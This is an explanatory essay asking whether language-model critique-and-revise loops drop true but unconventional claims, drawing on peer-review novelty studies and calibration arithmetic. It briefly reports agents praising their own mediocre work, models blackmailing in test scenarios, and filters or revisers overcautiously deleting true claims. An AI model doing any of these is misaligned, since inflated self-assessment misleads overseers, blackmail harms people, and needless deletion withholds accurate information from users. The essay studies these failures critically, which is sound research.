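# Does self-critique make language models conservative? What critique-and-revise steps remove, and whether it was true

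## What does it mean for self-critique to make a model conservative?

In self-critique, a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that generates text) lists faults in a draft it has written, and then a model, usually the same one, rewrites the draft in response. One round of this is a critique-and-revise step. Developers use these steps to remove errors, harmful advice and clumsy wording without paying a person to read every draft.

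Self-critique can remove true statements along with false ones, because the critic may object to a correct claim and the rewrite may then drop it. The open question is whether this happens more often to true claims that sound unlikely, as some people say it does to novel research in peer review. Such a loss would be hard to notice, because the revised text would contain fewer mistakes than the draft, and a reader who never saw the draft would not know that a claim was missing.

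### The loop on a text of four claims

Imagine a model that knows what a well-read geologist knew in 1920, including the work of Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who argued that continents drift. It drafts a short text with four claims:

1. The same fossil reptile, *Mesosaurus*, turns up in Brazil and in southern Africa.
2. The Earth is less than two billion years old.
3. South America and Africa once formed a single land mass and have since drifted apart.
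4. Greenland is moving west by ten metres a year or more.

The claims about the fossil and drift are true. The other two are false, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and Greenland moves by centimetres a year, though Wegener did argue for the larger figure. A claim is unconventional, whether or not it is true, if most informed judges would think it unlikely before seeing the argument for it. The claims about drift and Greenland's speed are unconventional in this sense, because most geologists of 1920 would have doubted them while accepting the claims about the fossil and the Earth's age.

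The model then gets its draft back with an instruction to list the faults. Each fault it alleges in a claim is an objection. One sound objection is that the longitude measurements behind Greenland's speed, made decades apart, could be off by as much as the supposed movement. The objection to drift is that no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor. Geologists did say this to Wegener, who had no good reply, but it was a mistaken reason to give up the claim because the continents had moved. The critique contains no objection to the Earth's age because the model makes the same error when it critiques as when it writes.

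The model then rewrites the draft in response to the critique. For each objection, it could answer the point and keep the claim, or it could weaken, retract or drop the claim. Suppose it drops both claims that drew objections. The revised text keeps one true claim (the fossil) and one false claim (the Earth's age), so it is half true, as the draft was. The true-claim loss, the share of a draft's true claims that the revised text drops or retracts, is one in two. The lost claim is also the only true one that would have surprised a geologist of the day.

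Real loops vary in ways that affect the outcome. They may run once or many times. The critic may be the same model, a second copy with different instructions, or a different model. It may also have a new source of information, such as a search engine or a program that tests the answer. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction when the same model revises with no new evidence, tool output or outside feedback. The geologist model was doing this. If the critic had been given new longitude readings from Greenland, the correction would not have been intrinsic, and one would expect the critic's objections to be better.

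### Constitutional AI and Self-Refine

The two best-known early versions of the loop had different purposes, and neither was meant to preserve true claims. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the loop to produce training data. The researchers gave a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer without it. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advised against the break-in. They ran four rounds per prompt, each with instructions drawn at random from sixteen written principles, the "constitution", and trained a model on the revised answers. In a further stage, a model, rather than people, judged which of two answers was less harmful.

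When the researchers read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. Over successive rounds of revision, harmlessness scores rose and scores for pure helpfulness fell. The method achieved its goal of harmlessness despite the flawed critiques, but the scores don't measure how many true and harmless statements the revisions may also have removed.

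*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made the loop into a general method that needs no training. The same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in its context. It stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback indicates that the draft needs no more work. Across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and turning a negative review into a positive one, the method improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

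In mathematics, self-critique raised scores by 0.2 points at most. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, so the first answer stood. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that an answer was wrong. This failure differs from the geologist's because a critic that raises no objections leaves both mistakes and bold claims in place.

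### Where such loops run in 2026

The method has since spread to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes one agent that builds a web page and another that inspects the page and writes a detailed critique, for 5 to 15 rounds. The engineer split the roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

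*Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematical agents as increasingly organised around repeated proof generation, critique and revision. In Rethlas, a system introduced in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one agent writes a proof and another checks it. If the proof fails, it goes back with feedback for another attempt. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, likens the pair to "one mathematician and a referee". A surprising theorem can still have a proof whose steps anyone can check, which gives a referee of proofs an advantage the geologist's critic lacked.

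Conservatism is harder to define for hypotheses in biology. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate, criticise and refine research hypotheses. Its default criteria are that hypotheses be both plausible and novel. These criteria conflict for an unconventional claim, which is more novel but seems less plausible.

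The loop also still produces training data, as it did in 2022. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline, whose last step has Claude review a whole conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the answer. Models trained on data made without that step misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, such as ones that gave them a chance to blackmail someone. With the step, the rate was about 1%. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a pipeline in which Claude Opus 5 generated, rewrote and scored the texts. Revision steps evidently help, but if they are biased against some kinds of true claim, the bias would also affect the next model, which learns from the revised text.

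*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits revision partly because rewriting can make a good answer worse. The model first scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each of a list of principles, and rewrites it only if a score falls below 3.

### Four meanings of "conservative"

A conservative revision could mean, first, one that loses unconventional content. This meaning matters most for what follows, and the geologist's revision is an example. Critique can also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's web-design loop, the critic had instructions to reward originality, and most rounds made the pages more distinctive. After nine rounds on a site for a Dutch art museum, the agent had a polished, conventional landing page with a dark theme. In the tenth, it discarded this page and built a three-dimensional gallery to walk through. A web page cannot be false, so this example is not evidence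 about how critique affects true claims, but it suggests that the direction of the changes depends on what the critic is told to look for.

"Conservative" could also mean cautious in tone. Softening is weakening a claim or limiting its scope while still asserting it, as when "the continents drifted apart" becomes "the continents may have drifted apart". Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, sort each claim in a rewritten paragraph into one of six classes: kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped to the tested settings, retracted, or dropped. A retraction states that the claim, as first made, does not hold or has not been shown. Weakened and scoped claims count as softened, while retracted and dropped claims make up the loss. The distinction matters because a softened claim still reaches the reader, and softening is sometimes the right repair. Goren, Galil and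 El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, recall that Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The statement would have been true without the words "very first".

Conservatism can also mean inertia, a tendency to keep the first draft. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models up to five rounds to reconsider their answers. When the models chose from a fixed list of options, they rarely changed a wrong first choice to the right one. They changed free-text answers more often, which helped in early rounds but increasingly made the answers worse in later ones. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist changing text because they wrote it, using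 drafts that broke an instruction and edits that an automatic checker had confirmed as fixes. In 85 comparisons, models rejected good fixes to their own drafts about as often as fresh models that hadn't written them, although the sample was too small to exclude a difference of less than about 13 points. Whatever its cause, inertia makes a model less likely to remove unconventional content, such as continental drift, from its draft.

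Political conservatism is not meant. Neither continental drift nor the speed of Greenland belongs to the left or the right.

### The hypothesis

Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that among true claims, the chance of removal is higher for unconventional ones than for conventional ones:

P(removed | true, unconventional) > P(removed | true, conventional)

The hypothesis is that self-critique removes a larger share of a model's unconventional true claims than of its conventional ones, counting both dropped and retracted claims as removed. A critique-and-revise loop that removes 4% of the unconventional true claims and 1% of the conventional ones fits the hypothesis. Removing 30% of both would be bad, but it would not fit because the rates are equal. False claims don't count toward either rate. No published study appears to have compared these rates directly, though existing experiments each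 measure some part of the comparison.

A much easier test would be to count the unconventional claims before and after revision and see whether revision removes them at a higher rate than other claims. It probably does, but that alone wouldn't show that self-critique makes a model conservative, because unconventional claims are also more often false. If judges are well informed, the claims they think unlikely will be wrong more often than the ones they accept. The invented numbers below illustrate the problem.

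| Claims | True | False | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, in the draft | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Conventional, removed | 9 (10%) | 8 (80%) | 17 (17%) |
| Unconventional, in the draft | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Unconventional, removed | 3 (10%) | 56 (80%) | 59 (59%) |

This critic treats both kinds of claim alike, removing a tenth of the truths and four fifths of the falsehoods in each group. Yet it removes 59 unconventional claims and only 17 conventional ones, so anyone who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that it was biased against bold ideas. Now suppose the hypothesis is correct and the critic removes 9 of the 30 unconventional truths instead of 3. The loss of unconventional truths triples, but the total number of unconventional claims removed, which is easy to count, rises only from 59 to 65.

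Liao and colleagues ran into the same problem with real text. GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, retracted far more of the authors' claims than any other model in their main comparison, which looks like excessive caution. Two doctoral students then checked a set of its changes against the full papers. Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary, and none retracted a claim that both thought the paper supported. The students judged support in the paper, which is narrower than truth, and did not sort the claims by how unconventional they were, but their check still shows that a count of retractions alone would have given the wrong impression.

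A critic also has to judge how likely each claim is, and the usual standard for such judgements is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and truth. If a calibrated model gives 100 claims 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are true. Calibration is a property of groups of claims, so a model that gave every claim 60% would be calibrated wherever 60% of the claims were true, even though its scores would not distinguish true claims from false ones. A calibrated model also may not stay calibrated when it reasons before answering. Bai and colleagues found that their model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it chose directly between two answers, but when it reasoned in writing first, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Their model dates from 2022, and newer ones may do better.

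Goren and colleagues split a text into single claims and ask the model to state its confidence in each. They replace any claim below a chosen threshold with a vaguer one, or leave it out if no vaguer version passes. This can remove a true claim even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. A geologist who gave continental drift a 10% chance in 1920 could have been perfectly calibrated if one in ten of the claims he held at 10% turned out to be true. Any threshold above 10% would still have removed drift along with the false claims.

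## Is human peer review biased against novelty?

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's grant proposals and papers, has long had a reputation for rejecting new ideas. Much of that reputation rests on stories. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) retell this story in *Is novel research worth doing?* and ask whether such mistakes are systematic. Stories can't answer that question, because people who write about peer review tend to pick the cases where it failed.

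Studies of large numbers of submissions disagree. Reviewers seem to mark down very novel grant proposals, but a group of 49 journals accepted novel papers more often than other papers. Both results concern whole proposals or papers rather than single claims, and nobody checked which ideas were true. These results bear on the self-critique hypothesis only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in places.

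### Grant proposals

The best evidence of a penalty for novelty comes from a real grant competition at an American medical school, which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) helped the school run as an experiment and reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. The competition asked for ideas about endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system) rather than full research plans. It drew 150 single-author proposals, about six pages long on average. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators, only some of whom had published on the disease. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which made 2,130 pairings. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

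To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the vocabulary that medical libraries use to index papers. The researchers calculated the share of each proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and ranked the proposals by that share. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores.

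The drop in scores came from the most novel fifth of the proposals. At the low end of the scale, a little more novelty raised the score. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* quotes the botanist Edgar Anderson on a similar pattern in how scientists judge each other. He wrote that colleagues usually treat a scientist who is one jump ahead of them as a leader, and one who is two jumps ahead as an eccentric.

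*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier working paper by the same team, gives the often-repeated figure that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150. It described the penalty as uniform, but the journal version does not. The working paper also found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

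The experiment provides weaker evidence about novelty than its design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, so they could measure how an evaluator's expertise affects scores. They could not randomly assign novelty, so their estimate of the novelty penalty depends on statistical controls, which they had for only the 689 pairings where the proposal's author worked at the host university. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. Adding further controls barely changed the adjusted estimate, which is reassuring, but the researchers could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case some of the penalty was deserved.

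Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers penalise novelty to protect their own work from rivals, since the evaluators closest to a proposal's subject were not especially hard on it when it was novel. They also found no evidence that reviewers know less about novel work and so make larger errors in both directions, because scores for novel proposals were no more scattered than scores for the rest. The researchers favour a third explanation, that experts judge an unfamiliar idea by rules of thumb that work inside their field and fail outside it. They reached it mostly by elimination, and a dislike of ideas whose odds of success nobody can estimate would also fit the novelty result.

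Evaluators' expertise had a separate effect on scores. Those whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those whose publications were furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that seeing a proposal's flaws takes more knowledge than seeing its merits, so experts notice more flaws.

Other research on funding also suggests a bias against novelty, though less firmly. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study by Veugelers and colleagues that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council. It also reports the view that reviewers fixate on feasibility and possible pitfalls, which fits poorly with the working paper's finding that feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the evidence, concludes that peer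 review is "probably anti-innovation".

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) examined both successful and unsuccessful applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and found no statistically significant association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding. The paper treats this as support for the claim that funders select conventional ideas. That interpretation is hard to accept, because a funder that preferred conventional ideas should have rejected novel ones more often, and the data do not show that it did.

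### Published papers

Researchers can study published papers to see whether the novel ones were harder to publish. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. One paper that counted as novel reported that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that suppresses gene activity. It cited a journal on gene expression alongside journals on clinical psychiatry, and 9 of its 861 journal pairs were new.

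Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field on this measure. Over 15 years, such a paper had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% than a comparable paper with no new pairs. In the first two years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited, and their eventual advantage came from citations in other fields. These papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of recent citations per paper) about 17% lower.

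This looks like undervaluation by the experts nearest to the work, but citations don't show how reviewers judged the papers. Researchers with unusual papers may have chosen less prominent journals from the start. The study also contains no rejected manuscripts, so if reviewers held novel papers to a higher standard, the accepted ones would be unusually good and their later success would overstate the value of novelty. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds than ordinary ones of ending up in the least cited tenth rather than in the middle.

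In *Bias against scientific novelty*, Liang, Mao and Li (2023) examined how long 1,159 journals took to handle 778,345 articles. Articles that disrupted existing knowledge more took longer. Prestigious authors and institutions generally got faster handling, but this advantage shrank as novelty rose. The delay could come from resistance to new ideas, or from reviewers taking the time to follow an unfamiliar argument, as they should. Every article in the sample was eventually published.

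### Journals with their rejections included

Teplitskiy and colleagues had data on rejected manuscripts as well. They studied 27,323 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical-science journals, which together accepted 32% of them. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of submissions 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth.

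Those two results are compatible because a single paper can be both novel and conventional on this measure. The researchers took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and scored how often other papers cite the two together, compared with what chance would produce. They ordered the pairs from the most unusual to the most common. The paper's novelty depends on the pair a tenth of the way along this list, and its conventionality on the pair in the middle.

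Suppose a paper cites ten journals, nine on cell biology and one on acoustics. These make 45 pairs. The nine that include the acoustics journal are rare, and the other 36 are routine. If the pairs are ranked from rarest to most common, the pair a tenth of the way along is rare, so the paper scores high on novelty. The middle pair is routine, so the paper also scores high on conventionality. Papers like this, which combine mostly familiar sources with an unusual one, generally did best. Papers that drew on a wider range of journals did worse, and a one-standard-deviation increase in range went with 4.6% lower acceptance. *Cell* was an exception to the general preference for conventional papers, since it accepted fewer of the most conventional ones.

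Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals, reviewers' recommendations had no strong association with novelty in either direction, although reviewers for the physical-science journals were 5.8 percentage points more likely to favour the most novel fifth of papers than the least novel fifth. Editors sent novel papers out for review more often. Even among papers with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points.

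The main doubt about these figures is that many rejected manuscripts are missing. The researchers calculated novelty from the reference lists of published papers, so they mostly had to leave out manuscripts they could not trace to a later publication. About half of *Cell*'s rejections are missing for this reason, and the physical-science sample contains only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If journals rejected many novel papers that were never published, the data would make journals look more favorable to novelty than they are. The researchers think a severe distortion is unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance at *Cell* when they measured it in the original manuscripts they had.

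Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found neither a preference for novelty nor a penalty against it. The study covered 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its review scores. Huang called a paper disruptive if the work that followed it in the citation network looked unlike the work it had built on. Among accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and disruptiveness was −0.003. Scores vary less among accepted papers, which tends to shrink a correlation, but comparing them with rejected papers gave a similar result. Of the rejected papers with enough citation data, 10.3% were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of accepted papers. Missing papers weaken this comparison, because 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any index.

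These reviewers seem to have been indifferent to how disruptive a paper was, since a bias against disruptive work would have produced a clearly negative correlation. Huang suggests that they select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. The measure also gives some odd results, such as placing one prize-winning paper at only the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to what came before the paper.

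Huang did find that reviewers underrated one kind of paper, those that preceded a surge of citations between separate topics. On average, these papers ranked 15 percentile points higher for disruptiveness than for review score. This is consistent with the 49 journals accepting broad papers less often, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that novel work owes its success to readers in other fields. If human reviewers share a consistent weakness, it is more likely to be in judging research that crosses fields than in judging new ideas in general.

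### Novelty scores and unlikely claims

None of these measures shows whether a paper's claims depart from accepted views. A paper that cites acoustics and cell biology together would score as novel even if it only confirmed what textbooks say. An early paper arguing that the continents move would not score as novel if it cited only standard geology journals.

The measures also may not match what reviewers mean by "novelty". *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave higher scores for empirical novelty to papers with a larger share of recent references, and lower scores to those that relied on old ones. Scores for technical novelty hardly changed. To some extent, then, reviewers may call a paper novel because it is up to date, which is almost the opposite of differing from the rest of the field.

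*Peer review and the publication process* cites more relevant evidence from Mahoney that reviewers tend to accept papers with confirmatory results and reject papers that don't confirm established theories. Such a reviewer would have been hard on a paper proposing continental drift, even if its references were ordinary. But the same reviewer would also have stopped many false theories, and *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* argues that conservatism in peer review can keep errors out of science. None of the studies of novelty had data on which rejected results were true, so they couldn't separate the rejection of true results from the rejection of false ones.

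### Why grants and journals might differ

If the studies are right about both grants and journals, a model by Gross and Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues point to, could explain the difference without any bias. A surprising idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubted it beforehand. Grant applicants can answer those doubts only with a plan, while researchers who submit a finished paper can answer them with results. Fair-minded reviewers who like to learn something new would therefore turn down surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers.

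A simpler explanation is that editors made the decisions at the 49 journals, and they liked novelty more than the reviewers did. The medical school's competition had no editors, and awards went to the proposals with the highest average scores. The contrast is much smaller if we compare only the reviewers, who marked down very novel proposals and were roughly neutral about novel papers.

The two studies also covered different fields and measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues compared index terms in proposals about one group of diseases, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the journals cited in papers across the life and physical sciences. Neither team followed the same ideas from proposal to paper, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed to the different results.

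### Does the analogy hold for self-critique?

Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that self-interest produced the penalty on novel proposals. A language model that criticises its own draft has no rival theory to defend and no career to advance. This ought to make it fairer than a human reviewer, but perhaps not by much, because removing self-interest may not remove the penalty.

The model also has the same knowledge when it criticises as when it writes. A human reviewer may reject an idea because they lack the background that led the author to it, and a self-critic should make that mistake less often. But in the grant experiment, the evaluators who knew a subject best gave the lowest scores, and no critic is closer to a draft than the model that wrote it. If closeness has the same effect in models, a self-critic would probably find many faults. This need not favour conventional claims,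 since the effect in the experiment was about the same for novel and ordinary proposals, although the estimate was imprecise. A critic that was harsher in this way would raise the true-claim loss for both novel and conventional claims without widening the gap between them.

Shared knowledge includes shared errors, like the one about the Earth's age in the geologist's draft. If expert judgement fails on very novel ideas because it relies on rules learned from familiar ones, a model may have the same trouble, since it learned what is plausible from existing human writing.

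The biggest difference between self-critique and peer review is that human authors argue back. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match reviewers' criticisms with authors' replies for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. The strongest criticisms concerned a paper's concepts, logic and claim to be new. Authors mostly conceded on presentation and missing references, but were most likely to rebut criticisms of the work's novelty or contribution.

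So human authors resist criticism most where an unconventional claim would need defending. The sample includes only papers that were eventually accepted, so it leaves out authors who argued back and were rejected. Still, among these papers, those that drew stronger criticism were cited more over the next three years, so a severe objection didn't mean that a paper had little to offer. In a critique-and-revise step, the model that rewrites the draft could in principle defend it, but it is usually instructed to improve the text in response to the critique, and there is no separate author to object if it drops a good claim.

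A simple critique-and-revise loop usually has no editor either, so the critique goes straight to the rewrite. At *Cell*, a novel paper with lukewarm reviews had a better chance of acceptance than a less novel paper with the same reviews, because an editor could decide that the idea was worth the risk. Bell and colleagues revise only answers that score below a threshold, which is a crude substitute for an editor. The threshold can prevent an unnecessary rewrite, but it can't protect a particular claim once a rewrite begins.

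Peer review also seldom changes a text's content the way self-critique does. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite several studies in which the core content of manuscripts changed little between submission and publication, while the framing, tone and formatting changed more. Reviewers mostly affect whether and where a paper appears, and an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Huang counted 280 papers that ICLR rejected one year and accepted in a later one, and they were about as disruptive as papers it had never rejected. When a model deletes a claim from a draft, the claim is lost unless someone keeps the draft and checks it.

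The difference between grant and journal review suggests where self-critique might do the most harm. A system such as Co-Scientist, which criticises hypotheses before anyone has tested them, is like a grant panel. A checker of mathematical proofs, such as the one in Rethlas, is closer to a journal reviewer, who can see the results. If Gross and Bergstrom's explanation carries over to models, the loss of unconventional truths should be greatest when a draft states a surprising claim without evidence, and smallest when the critic can check the evidence.

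## Can a calibrated critic still remove more true claims when they are unconventional?

A calibrated critic can still remove more true claims when they are unconventional, without being biased. Even if its probabilities are exactly right, it has to decide what to do with claims it is unsure of. It is more often unsure of unconventional claims, so it can remove more of the true ones. This argument is mostly arithmetic on invented numbers, so it concerns how the gap in the hypothesis could arise, not whether real models have one.

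### When is a claim worth keeping?

Suppose the model that rewrites a draft (the reviser) thinks a claim is true with probability p. Let a be the cost of asserting a falsehood and b the cost of omitting a truth. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, because the claim may be false. Removing it has an expected cost of p × b, because it may be true. Keeping is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

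The right-hand side is the threshold. If printing a falsehood and leaving out a truth are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the reviser should keep any claim that is more likely true than false. The threshold is 0.75 if a falsehood is three times as bad as an omission, and 0.83 if it is five times as bad. The geologist who gave continental drift a 10% chance should have kept it only if leaving out a truth was more than nine times as bad as printing a falsehood.

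The idea is much older than language models. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much a mistake would matter before accepting one. For example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires a very high probability that this is true. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a general version of the rule for decisions such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. Their formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions, and reduces to the one above when those benefits are zero.

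Philosophers have found similar thresholds for belief. Carl Hempel noticed that if being right and being wrong count equally, the best policy is to believe whatever is more than 50% likely, as *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) recounts. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that anyone who aims to be accurate should believe whatever they are sufficiently confident of.

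*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the confidence threshold into test instructions. For example, a test could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points, a correct answer gains one and "I don't know" scores zero. A critique-and-revise step rarely comes with such instructions, so the reviser has to guess how bad each mistake is.

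### Why the threshold tends to be high

Readers complain about the false claims they find, but they seldom notice that a true one is missing. Developers who improve a system by studying its visible failures will therefore learn more about the harm from false claims than about the harm from omissions, and they will tend to set *a* too high relative to *b*.

Some standard measures of factual accuracy have the same asymmetry. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a popular kind of filter in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Like Goren and colleagues' method, it scores each claim separately, but it deletes those below a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff on a sample of already-checked answers so that, for example, 90% of filtered answers contain nothing false. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) that the usual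 score for such filters counts an empty answer as factually correct, so a filter could get a perfect score by deleting everything.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of true claims that survived, which was quite low at strict targets whichever way they scored the claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested a 90% target on answers to medical questions. The original scoring method kept 24% of claims on average and a better combination of scores kept 39%, so some of the loss came from poor scores rather than from the strict target.

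Filtering also removes many claims from newer models' answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, search Wikipedia and answer 60 questions from each of three collections. Before filtering, the retrieved passages supported between 76% and 88% of its claims. With a 95% target, the filter kept 43% of the claims in the best collection and 11% in the worst, so it must have deleted many supported claims. In the worst collection, only 17% of questions still had an answer. Their earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found that filtering kept between 4% and 31% of older models' claims at the same target.

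*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that deleting low-confidence claims made the remaining text more accurate for every model and dataset it covered, often by a large margin. These filters are stricter than the threshold rule above because their target applies to a whole answer. For an answer with ten independent claims to be free of errors 95% of the time, each claim has to be about 99.5% likely to be true. None of these studies sorted claims by how unconventional they were, so their results concern the loss of true claims in general.

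Benchmarks also create pressure in the other direction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so the best confidence threshold for answering is zero. Perhaps as a result, some models readily risk a wrong answer unless told otherwise. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, a Google model, declined to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is right if a mistake is about 0.6 times as bad as an omission.

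So a is more likely to be high for the critique than for the draft. A model may well write as if wrong guesses carried no penalty and then, when told to find faults, judge the same text as if only errors mattered. The draft would then contain many claims that the critique is bound to reject.

### Two hundred claims

Suppose a draft has 100 conventional claims, 90 of them true, and 100 unconventional claims, 50 of them true. The critic is equally good at judging both kinds. It objects to 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true claims of each kind.

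| Kind of claim | Did the critic object? | True | False | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 18 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Conventional | No | 72 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Unconventional | Yes | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Unconventional | No | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |

The last column is the share of claims in each row that are true. A calibrated reviser that knows how common true claims are in each group, and how often the critic is wrong, would assign these same probabilities. After the same objection, a conventional claim is still probably true and an unconventional one is probably false, because the conventional claim was much more likely to be true before the critic objected.

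The reviser now applies the threshold rule.

| Cost of a falsehood | Threshold | Conventional truths lost | Unconventional truths lost | Claims left | Share of those that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an omission | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 150 | 87% |
| Three times an omission | 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 124 | 90% |
| Five times an omission | 0.83 | 20% | 100% | 74 | 97% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reviser keeps every conventional claim the critic objects to and removes every unconventional one. It therefore removes a fifth of the true unconventional claims and none of the true conventional ones, so the hypothesis holds for this reviser even though neither it nor the critic is biased against unconventional claims.

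At a threshold of 0.75, the gap disappears. At 0.83, the reviser deletes all 100 unconventional claims, because even those that drew no objection have only an 80% chance of being true. The deleted claims include 40 truths that the critic had let through. The gap is now as wide as it can be unless the reviser keeps every conventional truth. The remaining text is 97% true and contains only conventional claims. A developer who measured only accuracy would consider this threshold the best of the three.

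True conventional claims are never removed at a higher rate than true unconventional ones. After the same verdict from the critic, an unconventional claim is always less likely to be true than a conventional one, so any threshold that removes the conventional claim also removes the unconventional one. The losses are equal at a threshold of 0.75 partly because the critic gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If its objections varied in strength, some would be strong enough to remove an unconventional claim but too weak to remove a conventional one, and some gap would appear at almost any threshold.

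Closing the gap means making more mistakes. At a threshold of 0.5, the reviser could restore the 10 lost unconventional truths, but only by also restoring the 40 unconventional falsehoods that drew objections. Or it could delete the conventional claims that drew objections, which would equalize the loss rates but remove 18 more truths to get rid of 8 falsehoods. A simple loop that deletes whatever the critic objects to does the latter. It loses 20% of the truths in both groups because it ignores how plausible each claim was to begin with, so in this example it treats the groups more equally than the threshold reviser but makes more mistakes.

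### The same problem in criminal justice

The same arithmetic came up about a decade ago in research on risk scores for defendants. COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

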